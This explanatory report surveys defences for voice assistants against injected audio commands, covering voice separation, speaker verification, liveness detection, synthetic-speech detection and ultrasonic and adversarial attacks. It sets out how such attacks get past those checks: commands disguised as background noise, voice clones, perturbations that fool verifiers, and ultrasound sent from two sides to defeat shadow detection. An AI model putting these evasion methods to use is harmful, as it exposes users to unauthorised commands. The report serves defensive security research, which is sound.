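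With two or more microphones, software can also use the direction a sound comes from. Sound travels about 34 cm in a millisecond. If two microphones are 10 cm apart and a person speaks in line with them, the voice reaches the far microphone about 0.3 milliseconds after the near one, which is nearly five samples at 16,000 samples a second. A voice from straight ahead reaches both at the same time.

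The simplest method shifts one recording to cancel the delay for a chosen direction, then adds the two recordings together. Sound from that direction lines up and becomes stronger, while sound from elsewhere partly cancels out. Neural networks can combine these delays with the patterns they use for a single microphone. On WHAMR!, the model in *Moving Speaker Separation via Parallel Spectral-Spatial Processing* scored 11.4 dB with one microphone and 13.9 dB with several, so the extra microphones reduced the error from about 7% to 4% of the voice's energy.

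Separating voices by direction requires a microphone array and software with access to each microphone's signal. A doctored recording usually provides neither, and any directional information in it reflects the place where it was recorded. Echoes from the walls of a room also make one source appear to be in several places, and people move around while they talk.

Direction is least useful when the attacker and user are in line with the device. Liu and colleagues' attacks worked best head-on, which may be where the user is too. And a direction has no name attached, so the assistant still has to decide which one is the user's. It could take the direction of the wake word as a starting point, provided that the user said it and has not moved since. (Arrays can also help to distinguish a mouth from a loudspeaker, which is a separate task.)

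### Mistakes that matter to a defence

A good average score can hide mistakes that would help an attacker. One of the most common is leakage, where part of the user's voice ends up on the other track. If that track contains nothing else, it may be mistaken for a second person repeating the user's request. If it also contains an injected command, the leaked speech makes the track sound more like the user, so a voice comparison is more likely to miss the attack.

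Yepdjio Nkouanga and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing the transcripts of the two tracks. With MossFormer2, the transcripts were suspiciously similar for 79 of 3,000 clean artificial mixtures (2.6%) and 122 of 659 segments from meetings recorded with one distant microphone (18.5%). Some of these may be false alarms, since two people in a short exchange can easily use the same words, but the difference between the two rates is large.

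Their remedy was to delete a word from one track only if separate software detected the other speaker at that point, the other transcript contained the same word, and the times overlapped. In the distant-microphone segments with heavy leakage, this reduced the word error rate from 76% to 58%. Deleting words whenever they appeared in both transcripts raised it to 84%. A defence could use the same three conditions to recognise a second track that only repeats the user.

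A more dangerous mistake is for the separator to leave the attack in the user's track. The second track is then almost empty, so everything looks normal, but the assistant still receives the command. This is most likely when the injected audio does not resemble a second voice. According to *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), developers optimise separators to split speakers from each other, not speech from the varied sounds of a home. A command disguised as background noise falls outside that task. An adversarial perturbation may not contain a voice at all, so there is no reason to expect the separator to give it its own track.

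Noise removal is not an easy solution either, because it keeps only speech, and running it before the detector might erase evidence of the attack. If the assistant still received the original sound, the attack could succeed while the detector examined a harmless recording.

Separation can also fail when the number of voices doesn't match the number of output tracks. Suppose a user and two colleagues are talking and the model returns only two tracks. It may put both colleagues on one track, where "send" from one and "it to Anna" from the other could join into a command that nobody gave. It may instead combine the user with one colleague. If one of the colleagues is an attacker, the injected command could share a track with the user or with the other colleague.

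A model that estimates the number of voices can avoid this, but only if it gets the number right. It merges different people's voices if it stops too early, and can split one person's voice in two if it continues too long.

In the most ordinary case, the user is speaking alone and a model with two outputs should leave one silent. But SI-SDR is undefined for a silent true track, because its energy is zero. Klement and colleagues chose a different training loss to avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained MossFormer2 with SI-SDR, and every mixture in their data sets has two or three voices, so their results don't show how quiet the second track would be when only one person is speaking.

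### How loud is the second track?

One way to deal with faint leakage is to ignore a second track that is too quiet to matter. CADV's separation check does this with the ratio

r = RMS(x̂_other) / RMS(x̂_user)

The root mean square (RMS) of a track, the square root of its average squared sample, measures its level. If the second track's level is 0.02 and the user's is 0.10, the ratio r is 0.2. In decibels, this is 20 log₁₀(0.2), so the second track is about 14 dB below the user's. Liu and colleagues call r an energy ratio, but it compares levels. Energy depends on the square of the level, so the second track in this example has 4% of the energy of the user's track.

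The check flags the input only if r exceeds a threshold, whose value Liu and colleagues do not give. In the invented examples below, the user's level is always 0.10. "Pass" means the second track is loud enough to go on to the next check, and "drop" means the defence ignores that track.

| What is on the second track | Level | Ratio | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
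| Faint leakage from the user | 0.004 | 0.04 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Quiet injected command | 0.008 | 0.08 | Pass | Drop | Drop |
| Fan | 0.010 | 0.10 | Pass | Drop | Drop |
| Louder injected command | 0.020 | 0.20 | Pass | Pass | Drop |
| Colleague on the phone | 0.050 | 0.50 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

No threshold passes the quiet command and drops the fan, because the fan is louder. The colleague passes at every setting despite being harmless.

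A low threshold is probably better for security. If the fan noise passes, later checks can still reject it, whereas dropping a quiet command lets the attack go unchecked. But a low threshold also sends more faint, distorted tracks to the voice comparison, which is less reliable on them.

The length of the recording also matters. Suppose the injected command has a level of 0.02 but lasts only one second, while the user talks for ten. Averaged over the whole recording, the second track's level falls to about 0.006, and its ratio to the user's level falls from 0.2 to 0.06. Measuring shorter stretches avoids this dilution, but when the user pauses, dividing by the user's near-zero level makes any background sound look loud.

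The training score, SI-SDR, ignores loudness, so training with it doesn't teach a model to return its tracks at the right levels. If the second track comes out at half its proper level, the ratio is also halved, and the louder command in the table would drop from 0.20 to 0.10. A designer could correct this by adjusting each track's volume so that the two tracks add up as closely as possible to the original mixture. Liu and colleagues don't describe such a correction, so a threshold that suits one separator may not suit another.

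## Can it check who is speaking?

A voice check can stop most strangers who speak clearly for several seconds. It is much weaker against a one-second command that overlaps the user's speech, and it offers little protection against a recording or a good imitation of the user.

### Turning a voice into numbers

The check compares speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when they come from the same person. *Guided Speaker Embedding* (Horiguchi, Moriya and colleagues, 2024) describes how a widely used network, ECAPA-TDNN, computes them. The software cuts the speech into overlapping 25-millisecond frames and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands in each. The network converts every frame into a longer list of numbers. A pooling step then averages these lists over the recording, weighting some frames more than others, and calculates how much each number varies.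 A final layer reduces the result to 192 numbers, however long the recording is.

Horiguchi and colleagues trained the network to identify the speaker in each of 1.24 million clips from 7,205 people. Their training loss rewards the network for placing each clip closer to its own speaker than to any other, by a set margin. After training, the network can also place speakers who were not in the training data.

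To compare two embeddings, a and b, most systems use cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two embeddings. The double bars stand for the length of an embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

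Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the user's was (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3. A new recording gives (2, 2, 1), also of length 3. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and dividing by the product of the lengths, 9, gives a similarity of 0.89. A second recording gives (1, −2, 2), and its similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would accept the first voice as the user's and reject the second.

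Thresholds in practice can be much lower. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (Gautam, 2026) tested several models on live customer calls, and the best one reached its equal error rate at a threshold of about 0.33. Two short recordings of the same person can therefore have quite different embeddings.

### With and without enrolment

One design compares each command with a voice that the user enrolled earlier. It tests the right thing, whether the speaker is the user, but it requires registration and rejects guests.

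The other design compares two voices in the same recording. CADV uses a network called CAM++ to compute an embedding for each of its two separated tracks, and flags the input if the embeddings are too dissimilar. It needs no enrolment. Liu and colleagues argue that conventional speaker verification also copes poorly with noise and adds too much delay to a live conversation.

The table shows what each design should do if separation and voice comparison work perfectly.

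| Who is speaking | Comparison with the enrolled user | Comparison of two tracks |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Accepts | Nothing to compare |
| A guest alone | Rejects | Nothing to compare |
| A stranger, while the user is silent | Rejects | Nothing to compare |
| The user and a stranger giving a command | Rejects the stranger's track | Flags a difference |
| The user and a colleague on the phone | Rejects the colleague's track | Flags a difference |
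| The user and a clone of the user's voice | Accepts both | Finds no difference |

Comparing two tracks can show only that the voices differ, not which speaker has the right to give commands, because the similarity is the same whichever track comes first. This design also misses an attacker who waits until the user has finished talking, unless the assistant has stored the user's voice from earlier in the conversation.

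One possible compromise, which Gautam tested, is to use the first 15 seconds of each call as the reference and compare later speech with it. This works for guests and needs no registration, but it trusts whoever speaks first. It also suits phone calls better than smart speakers, where a request may last only five seconds.

### Error rates on clean speech

The usual test, VoxCeleb1-O, consists of 37,611 pairs of clips from celebrities' YouTube videos. The software must decide whether the two clips in each pair come from the same person. According to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), an older statistical method had an equal error rate of 8.8%. Among newer systems, *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) lists published rates of 0.87% for ECAPA-TDNN, 0.71% for CAM++ and 0.29% for ReDimNet2-B6.

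These figures are somewhat optimistic because many of the pairs are easy to tell apart. On a harder list, which compares only people of the same gender and nationality, the three rates rise to 2.12%, 1.66% and 0.99%. Members of a household often share an accent, so the harder list is probably a better guide to performance in a home.

An equal error rate also doesn't show how many genuine matches a system rejects at a strict threshold. In *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025), a fairly standard network rejected 13.4% of genuine matches on the harder list when set to accept only one impostor in 1,000, and 27.9% when set to accept one in 10,000.

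### Short and noisy speech

A spoken command may last only a second or two. In *FineSpeaker*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how speech length affects equal error rates on VoxCeleb1-O. They trained their own versions of the older models, so their rates for full clips differ slightly from the published ones.

| Model | Full clip | 2 seconds | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
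| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.98% | 2.88% | 7.41% | 18.61% |
| CAM++ | 0.84% | 2.23% | 5.86% | 15.69% |
| ReDimNet-B4 | 0.57% | 1.62% | 4.17% | 11.25% |
| FineSpeaker | 0.67% | 1.73% | 3.84% | 9.12% |

A short clip contains only a few speech sounds, so its embedding depends heavily on what the person said. FineSpeaker, which Yin and colleagues designed for short speech, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. All four models also did much worse on a Chinese data set, where CAM++ had an equal error rate of 7.7% on full clips and 21.2% on one-second clips.

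Noise and poor connections add to the errors. Borodin and colleagues made 26 degraded versions of the VoxCeleb1-O clips, using noise, echoes, filters and audio compression. With four-second clips, their starting model had an equal error rate of 1.60% on the original sound and 7.21% on the degraded versions. After more training on seven data sets, the rates fell to 0.35% and 1.99%. But the training included the same types of degradation as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in conditions the researchers did not simulate.

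The results were far worse on real phone calls. Gautam inserted a second real speaker into silent parts of 400 customer calls, at no more than half the peak level of the original recording. The software had to decide whether each segment, usually a second or less, came from the caller. CAM++ had the lowest equal error rate, 28.69%, and ECAPA-TDNN had 29.78%. On hand-labelled live calls, the best model's rate was 30.57%.

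Many things could explain the gap between this result and the 5.86% for one-second clips. The calls had phone-quality sound, the second voice was quiet, and many of the callers were men speaking Hindi, whose voices are harder to tell apart than those of a mixed group. The study is a single-author preprint, and it seems odd that ECAPA-TDNN did no better than chance on the live calls when it did about as well as the other models on the constructed ones. Even so, the study's conditions are much closer to a quiet voice behind a user than VoxCeleb's are.

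Cleaning the sound first didn't solve the problem. DeepFilterNet, a noise-removal program, raised the equal error rates of the four useful models by 2 to 5 percentage points. Another program slightly improved ECAPA-TDNN but made CAM++ worse. Gautam suggests that noise removal smooths away fine details that distinguish one voice from another, and recommends checking the speaker on the original sound.

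A person's own voice varies too. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) averaged the results of 12 models on emotional speech. The equal error rate was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 25.6% when the person enrolled in a neutral voice and then sounded fearful. It was 19.1% when both recordings were fearful, so the change in emotion explains only part of the increase. Five of the models had no specific training in recognising speakers, which probably raised all three figures, and the researchers could not verify every detail of the tests. But if the pattern holds, an assistant may be more likely to reject its user in an emergency.

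### What overlap does to an embedding

In all these tests, only one person speaks at a time. Horiguchi and colleagues measured the effect of overlap by mixing three other people's speech into one clip of each VoxCeleb1-O pair. On average, other voices overlapped 61% of the target speaker's speech, more than in most real conversations. ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate rose from 0.88% to 14.11%.

Using only the moments when the target spoke alone reduced the rate slightly, to 12.84%. These moments were often too short to be useful, and in about a quarter of the mixtures there were none.

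Separating the voices first should help, but any mistakes affect the embedding. The pooling step is mainly a weighted average:

m = Σ a_t h_t

Here h_t is the list of numbers for frame t, and a_t is its weight. The weights add up to 1. If some frames on the attacker's track contain leftover speech from the user, they pull the average towards the user's voice.

As a simplified example, suppose every frame of the user's speech gives (1, 0) and every frame of the attacker's gives (0, 1). A clean track of the attacker has a similarity of 0 to the user. If leftover user speech makes up 30% of that track, its average becomes (0.3, 0.7) and the similarity rises to 0.39. If the attacker's speech also makes up 10% of the user's track, the similarity between the two tracks is 0.49. With a threshold of 0.33, the check would treat both tracks as the same person and miss the attack.

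Distortion can cause the opposite mistake. A separator may remove frequencies from a voice or add faint artificial sounds, and these changes can alter the speaker's embedding. *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (2023) reports that unwanted sounds in home recordings affected the embeddings of every network tested.

Leftover speech can make two people seem alike, and distortion can make one person seem like two. Changing the threshold to reduce one mistake makes the other more common. Liu and colleagues found fixed thresholds unreliable for quiet tracks, and CADV adjusts its threshold based on the second track's relative loudness.

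Another approach, tested by Horiguchi and colleagues, is to tell the embedding network when each person is speaking and exclude frames in which the target is silent. The equal error rate fell to 4.04% on the overlapping speech but rose from 0.88% to 1.09% on single voices. The researchers supplied the true speaking times, which an assistant would have to estimate.

In *Learning Speaker-Activity-Conditioned WavLM Speaker Embeddings with Real Conversational Data*, Singh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing network in a similar way. They labelled each moment as silence, the target speaker alone, other people alone, or overlap, and trained the network on 134 hours of real meetings. They report that it confused speakers less often. Both methods might avoid some of the damage caused by separation, because they compute the embedding from the original mixture. But if the timing software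 doesn't recognise a disguised command as speech, it won't list the command's speaker, and the network won't produce an embedding to check.

### Several enrolled users

A shared smart speaker may accept commands from anyone in the household who has enrolled. Each extra person gives a stranger another chance to match. If the chance of matching any one user is p, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching at least one of N users is:

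P(accepted) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1% and five users, this is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. With CAM++'s 5.86% error rate on one-second clips, it would be about 26%.

The comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same recording of the stranger and relatives may sound alike. A stranger who doesn't sound like one member of a family may not sound like the others either. In the 1% example, the share of strangers who match at least one user must be between 1%, if the same strangers match everyone, and 5%, if no stranger matches more than one user.

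To keep the total at 1% under the independence assumption, the designer would have to reduce p to about 0.2%. This requires a stricter threshold, which rejects more genuine users. The designer could instead identify who started the request and compare the rest of the speech only with that person's voice. This requires one comparison instead of five, but other members of the household can't add to the request.

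Enrolment also doesn't entitle someone to give every command. A child may be allowed to play music but not to unlock the door, so the assistant needs separate rules for what each person can do.

### Voices that pass the check

The loudspeaker and the room may lower the similarity score of a replayed recording, but ordinary changes in the user's position or microphone would also lower the score. Liveness detection, which tries to determine whether speech came from a mouth or a loudspeaker, uses different evidence.

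With voice cloning, the attacker doesn't need a recording of the user saying the command. The better the clone reproduces the qualities that an embedding measures, the harder it is to reject. Liu and colleagues have not tested CADV against replay or cloning.

An attacker can also target the verifier with an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change that raises a sound's score from below the threshold to above it. To a person, the voice may still sound like someone other than the enrolled user. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 628,000 such samples, aimed at eight verification models. The collection includes samples that they played through loudspeakers and re-recorded on other devices.

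Wang and colleagues used audio perturbations to fool a speaker verifier into accepting the wrong person. They prepared the perturbations with a neural network trained to imitate the effects of playing and recording a sound, so that the attack would still work after playback. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least 33.5% of attacks succeeded when played through the air. They did not test whether the perturbations still work after overlapping with a user's speech and passing through a separator.

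Wang and colleagues also developed a detector that is trained only on genuine speech and flags sounds that don't fit. Earlier detectors tried to remove any perturbation and then checked whether the verifier's score had changed sharply. The researchers point out that this works less well when the attacker has targeted a different verifier from the one used for detection. The new detector's equal error rate was 11.2%, 8.6 points lower than the baseline, but at that setting it would flag about one in nine genuine recordings.

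A perturbation aimed at the speech recogniser can unintentionally affect the voice check too. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) altered recordings of 109 speakers so that the DeepSpeech recogniser would transcribe 16 chosen phrases. They compared the altered recordings with the originals, using a threshold that accepted one impostor in 1,000. All the altered recordings still matched their speakers for the shortest phrases, but only 44% to 75% did for the longest.

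The voice check might therefore detect some long perturbations, but most commands are short. Comparing each altered recording with its own original also made a match easier than comparing it with separate enrolment speech would have. The attacks required full access to the recogniser, and the researchers tested them only as sound files.

A voice check on its own is of little use when the user asks the assistant to summarise a recording. Most of the people in a recorded meeting aren't the user, and the assistant has to listen to them to summarise what was said.

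### Why keep the check?

Liu and colleagues argue that speaker recognition is too easy to fool to be a secure barrier. That is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but removing it would make attacks easier. Without it, an attacker can use their own voice or any synthetic one against every user they come near. An enrolled voice check forces the attacker to obtain a recording of the particular user, a convincing clone or a perturbation that fools the verifier. This is a small obstacle for a relative or someone targeting a public figure, but a much larger one for a stranger in a café.

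Even a fairly inaccurate check can stop many simple attacks. If CAM++ performed as well on separated speech as it does on clean one-second clips, then at its equal error rate it would reject about 94% of commands in strangers' voices and wrongly reject about 6% of the user's own. Gautam recommends a stricter threshold, arguing that accepting a bystander's speech is the worse mistake because the assistant can deal with a wrongly rejected user by asking a brief question.

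The enrolled design also helps with ordinary conversation. If the assistant can tell that a colleague's voice isn't the user's, it can ignore the colleague and carry on with the user's request without raising an alarm. Comparing two tracks doesn't allow this, so CADV has to decide from the words alone whether the second voice is giving a command.

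## How are replayed, ultrasonic and adversarial sounds detected?

An assistant with several microphones can detect most replayed and ultrasonic commands from small differences in what each microphone picks up. In quiet laboratories, these detectors are about 99% accurate. Adversarial perturbations are harder to detect because they may leave no physical trace, and the most accurate test so far has to examine the attacked model's inner workings. Few of these experiments included a user talking during the attack.

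### Mouths and loudspeakers

Liveness detection relies on physical differences between a mouth and a loudspeaker. A mouth changes shape with every speech sound, while a loudspeaker pushes air with a diaphragm that keeps its shape. Loudspeakers also reproduce some frequencies, especially very low ones, less faithfully than others.

Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, a study they first presented at a conference in 2022, describe what reaches a microphone as a product:

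y = h_air · h_source · x

Here x is the intended speech, h_source is the effect of the mouth or loudspeaker, and h_air is the effect of the path to the microphone. A detector needs h_source, but a single microphone records only the product. Weak low frequencies, for example, could come from a small loudspeaker or from the room. Meng and colleagues found that the spectrum of the same command changed drastically when they moved the device to another room, which is why detectors that use one microphone often fail in unfamiliar places.

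Some systems collect extra evidence instead, such as movement from a sensor that the user wears, the magnetic field of a loudspeaker, or Wi-Fi signals that a speaking person disturbs. These methods need additional equipment or a constant probing signal. Meng and colleagues' system, ArrayID, uses only the ring of microphones that many smart speakers already have. For each band of frequencies, it computes an "array fingerprint":

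fingerprint = std(log y₁, log y₂, …, log y_N)

Here, std is the standard deviation, so the fingerprint measures how much the recordings from the N microphones differ. If the speaker talks twice as loudly, every logarithm rises by the same amount, so the fingerprint doesn't change. ArrayID averages the fingerprint over the whole command because the mouth changes shape from one speech sound to the next. It then gives a small neural network this average and measurements of how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies.

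The ring of microphones makes the fingerprint fairly insensitive to the user's position. When a person walks round the device, some microphones become nearer and others further away, but the spread of distances hardly changes. In a simulation where the source moved between one and three metres away, the spread stayed almost constant with six microphones but varied from 0 to 7 centimetres with two.

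This explains why the fingerprint is stable, but not why it differs between a mouth and a loudspeaker. The derivation treats both as single points and attributes the differences between microphones to absorption by the air, which is tiny at speech frequencies over a few centimetres. Meng and colleagues acknowledge later in the study that neither source is a point. The fingerprints more likely differ because a mouth and a loudspeaker send out each frequency in different patterns of directions. The main evidence for ArrayID is therefore its test results.

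### New rooms, new people and noise

Twenty people spoke commands to two development boards with six and eight microphones. Commercial smart speakers don't give outsiders access to the sound from each microphone. The researchers then replayed the recordings from the same positions through 14 devices, including phones, tablets and loudspeakers. ArrayID missed 13 of the 22,539 replayed commands and rejected 40 of the 10,241 genuine ones, an overall accuracy of 99.84%.

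In that test, the same people and devices appeared in the training and test data. Other tests changed the conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same people and devices as in training | 99.84% |
| Different room | 99.30% |
| Person or loudspeaker moving | 98.2% |
| Another data set, partly from outdoors and vehicles | 97.78% |
| Person not in the training data | 92.97% |
| White noise at 45 dB | 98.8% |
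| White noise at 65 dB | 86.3% |

Changing the room hardly worsened detection, but the test involved only ten people, one replay device and one new room. On the data set recorded outdoors and in vehicles, the researchers' versions of two earlier detectors scored only 84% (with one microphone) and 82% (with two).

New users are a bigger problem for ArrayID. Its accuracy averaged 93% for users who were not in its training data, but was only 75% for one of them. Collecting genuine speech from each user helps. When ArrayID had a user's genuine commands and other people's replayed ones, it detected 99.68% of the replayed commands. The researchers did not report how often it rejected the user's genuine commands in this test. They estimate that enrolment could take less than three minutes, but a guest would not have enrolled.

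Noise is the most serious weakness for an assistant in a busy room. At 65 dB, roughly as loud as a noisy office or a quiet restaurant, about one decision in seven was wrong. The test noise was a steady hiss, and Meng and colleagues expect other people's voices to reduce accuracy too. They left that problem for future work and assumed that nobody else would talk during enrolment.

When a user talks over a replayed command, the microphone array records the live voice and the loudspeaker mixed together, so the fingerprint describes neither source. Separating the voices first would help only if the software estimated how each voice sounded at every microphone. A separator that returns a single track per voice discards the differences between microphones that ArrayID uses.

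ArrayID did detect some attempts to disguise a loudspeaker. One method adjusts the replayed sound so that its spectrum at a single microphone resembles live speech. ArrayID still detected 93% to 100% of these commands, depending on the loudspeaker, because the adjustment didn't reproduce the differences between microphones. It also detected all 200 attempts with two kinds of adversarial sound, because those also came from a loudspeaker. *Robust Detection of Machine-induced Audio Attacks in Intelligent Audio Systems* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) also uses a microphone array to detect several kinds of machine-made sound, which earlier defences had treated separately.

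Even a perfect liveness detector would not show whether a command was injected. A stranger who shouts a command is live, so the detector would accept it. A television, a colleague on speakerphone and a disabled user who talks through a speech device would all fail the check, although none of these is an attack. Liveness detection is also little use for a recording that the user uploads, because the assistant receives a file rather than sound from a room.

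### Finding synthetic speech

Another approach is to check the waveform for signs that software generated or altered the voice. This can work with one microphone and with uploaded files. The main public test is ASVspoof, a series of competitions whose latest edition is ASVspoof 5.

*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports that the training set contains genuine speech and the output of eight speech synthesisers. The final test has 16 attacks, including synthetic speech, voice conversion (making one person's speech sound like another's) and adversarial changes. The organisers also passed genuine and fake speech through several kinds of audio compression. According to *BreathNet* (2026), none of the attacks in the final test appear in the training data, so a detector can't succeed just by learning the quirks of the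 synthesisers it was trained on.

The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an equal error rate of 3.60% on this test. The rate ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on the attack, but only from 2.88% to 4.48% depending on compression. A detector's average is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform against the synthesiser an attacker chooses.

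*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.14%, less than an eighteenth of the best competition entry's. The detector found at least 99.9% of the samples for 15 of the 16 attacks. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because the developer measured its own detector and the competition entries had to follow rules about training data.

A very low error rate on one data set can also be misleading. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) trained a spoof detector on SpoofCeleb, where it reached an error rate of 0.16%. Combined with a speaker check, the whole system scored 0.04 on SpoofCeleb but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5, using a weighted measure of errors where lower is better.

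The attacks in ASVspoof 5 do not include speech replayed through a loudspeaker in a room. Echoes and a second voice could hide the traces of synthesis, and the loudspeaker and microphone add their own distortions. A designer would need to test a detector on overlapping speech before relying on it for live commands. Synthetic speech also has common harmless uses, such as directions from a navigation app, so detecting it does not prove an attack.

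### What ultrasound leaves behind

In an ideal microphone, the electrical signal would be exactly proportional to the sound pressure. Real microphones add a small extra term:

output = A·s + B·s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are constants. The squared term makes different frequencies interact. If two tones at 30,000 and 30,400 Hz arrive together, squaring their sum produces a tone at the difference, 400 Hz, which is within the range of speech. An ultrasonic command contains many frequencies whose differences reproduce a voice. The microphone's circuits then filter out the ultrasound and keep the voice.

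For an injected command v(t), Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, give the remaining signal as:

(B/2) · (v² + 2v + 1)

In the expression 1 + 2v + v², the 2v is the command, the 1 is a constant offset, and the v² is distortion. When v is 0.5, 2v is 1 and v² is 0.25, so the distortion is a quarter as large as the command. Squaring a voice creates frequencies that the original did not have, including very low ones that follow the loudness of the speech. A detector can look for these added frequencies as signs of an attack.

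Many ultrasonic attacks include a steady tone alongside the command. This tone can leave a more obvious trace, a straight line across a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time). If the tone is also ultrasonic in the recording, the device has to check for it before the audio is converted to the lower sampling rate that many speech models use.

*DolphinAttack* (2017) demonstrated the threat of ultrasonic commands in tests on Siri, Google Now, Alexa and four other assistants or control systems. It also showed that a simple classifier could distinguish recovered ultrasonic commands from ordinary speech, and recommended redesigning voice-controlled systems to resist the attack.

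Later work showed that the distortions earlier detectors relied on are unreliable evidence. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *EarArray* that the distortions vary between microphones. One measure worked on a Samsung phone but not on two iPhone models. A sophisticated attacker can also remove the distortions.

### Looking for an acoustic shadow

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on DolphinAttack, built EarArray, which detects ultrasonic attacks from the way a device blocks ultrasound before it enters the microphone.

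Sound bends easily around objects smaller than its wavelength. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 70 centimetres, so it bends around a smart speaker and reaches every side at a similar level. A 30,000 Hz sound has a wavelength of only about 1 centimetre, so the device casts an acoustic shadow, and microphones on the far side receive much less sound than those facing the source.

The microphones convert the ultrasound into an ordinary-sounding command, but its level still differs between microphones. The squared term in each microphone's response increases these differences, so a microphone that receives half the ultrasonic amplitude of another records the command at a quarter of the amplitude.

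EarArray measures the loudness of the speech at each microphone and calculates the range and standard deviation of these levels. It also calculates a number that compares the spectra from the two microphones whose levels differ most. A classifier uses these three numbers to decide whether the command arrived as ultrasound.

The EarArray prototype was a cylinder about the size of a smart speaker, with one microphone on top and four around the side. The tests used five commands, in synthetic speech and in recordings of 25 volunteers. EarArray detected attacks with about 99% accuracy and identified the quarter of the room they came from at least 97.89% of the time. Background noise lowered the detection rate slightly.

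Attempts to evade the detector by hiding the source behind an object or placing the device near walls reduced accuracy only to about 98%. Sending the command from both sides at once was more effective because it filled in the shadow. In the worst case, the detection rate fell to 85.7%.

EarArray can run as software, but existing products may not have suitable microphones. The prototype's microphones face different directions, while the smart speakers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed have all their microphones on the top surface. Phones are better suited because they have microphones on several sides. A phone prototype with three microphones was at least 96.8% accurate.

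The researchers tested ordinary and ultrasonic commands separately, although an attack may come while the user is talking. Suppose an ultrasonic command produces an energy of 1.0 at one microphone and 0.1 at another, a ratio of 10 to 1. If the user's voice adds 5.0 at both, the totals are 6.0 and 5.1, and the ratio falls to about 1.2, so the shadow almost disappears. Measuring during the user's pauses might reveal it if the command continues through them.

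### Jamming the command

SUAD's defence uses the same flaw in the microphone to disrupt ultrasonic commands rather than detect them. The phone constantly plays a quiet, high-pitched jamming sound. When an ultrasonic command arrives, its steady tone interacts with the jamming sound in the microphone and shifts it down to speech frequencies, where it garbles the command. When there is no attack, the jamming sound stays outside the range of speech.

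An attack can begin at any time and use different frequencies, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained the jamming sound on commands with random delays and several ultrasonic frequencies. They aimed to make a speech recogniser get more than 70% of the characters wrong. In tests on phones, the defence blocked over 98% of attempts using three types of inaudible attack.

To test whether the defence still let the user's commands through, the researchers played ordinary wake commands 100 times while an ultrasonic attack and the jamming sound were both present. They report that the defence did not interfere. This is encouraging but slightly surprising, because the jamming sound that garbles the attacker's command should also overlap the user's. Recognising a wake command is easier than understanding a longer request, so tests with full sentences would be more informative.

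Jamming can stop a command before the assistant acts, whereas a detector may flag it too late. But jamming doesn't produce a detection result that the assistant could combine with other checks or report to the user.

SUAD's constant sound may also be a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues object to an earlier jamming method because continuous ultrasound has been linked to headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and can disturb pets. SUAD needs little power because a phone's loudspeaker is close to its microphone, but it plays the sound at 18 kHz, which some children and young adults can hear.

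A shield would avoid this problem. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) proposes fitting a device's casing with acoustic metamaterials, structures whose shape controls how sound passes through them. The shield is meant to block ultrasonic commands, adversarial sounds and commands sent by laser, without extra software or changes to the electronics.

### Disturbing the sound

Adversarial perturbations need different tests because the attack may arrive in a file, with no loudspeaker or ultrasound to detect. Most of these tests assume that a perturbation is fragile. The attacker has tuned it to produce a particular output, so a small change to the audio may break the attack while leaving ordinary speech easy to understand.

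WaveGuard, a detector for speech recognisers, transcribes a recording, distorts the sound and transcribes it again. It flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. To distort the sound, it can round the samples to fewer possible values, change the sampling rate, filter out some frequencies or rebuild the speech from a simplified model of the voice.

WaveGuard measures the difference between two transcripts with the character error rate. This is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the reference transcript into the other, divided by the length of the reference. Changing "lights on" to "lights off" takes two edits, and the original has nine characters, including the space, so the rate is 2/9, or 22%. A weakness of this measure is that a small change in spelling can reverse a command, as it does here.

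Another test is to transcribe the first half of a recording on its own and check whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two should agree except perhaps for a word at the cut. If an attacker computed a perturbation for the complete recording, the first half alone may produce different words. The test has little text to compare when a command is only two words long.

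MVP-EARS detects adversarial audio by comparing the outputs of several speech recognisers instead of distorting the sound. The name refers to multiversion programming, in which engineers run independently written versions of a program and compare the results. Recognisers with different designs and training should agree on clear speech, but a perturbation computed for one of them may not fool the others. An attacker could try to fool them all, but that is harder. AudioHijack's successful transfer to related commercial models suggests that the protection also weakens if the recognisers are closely related.

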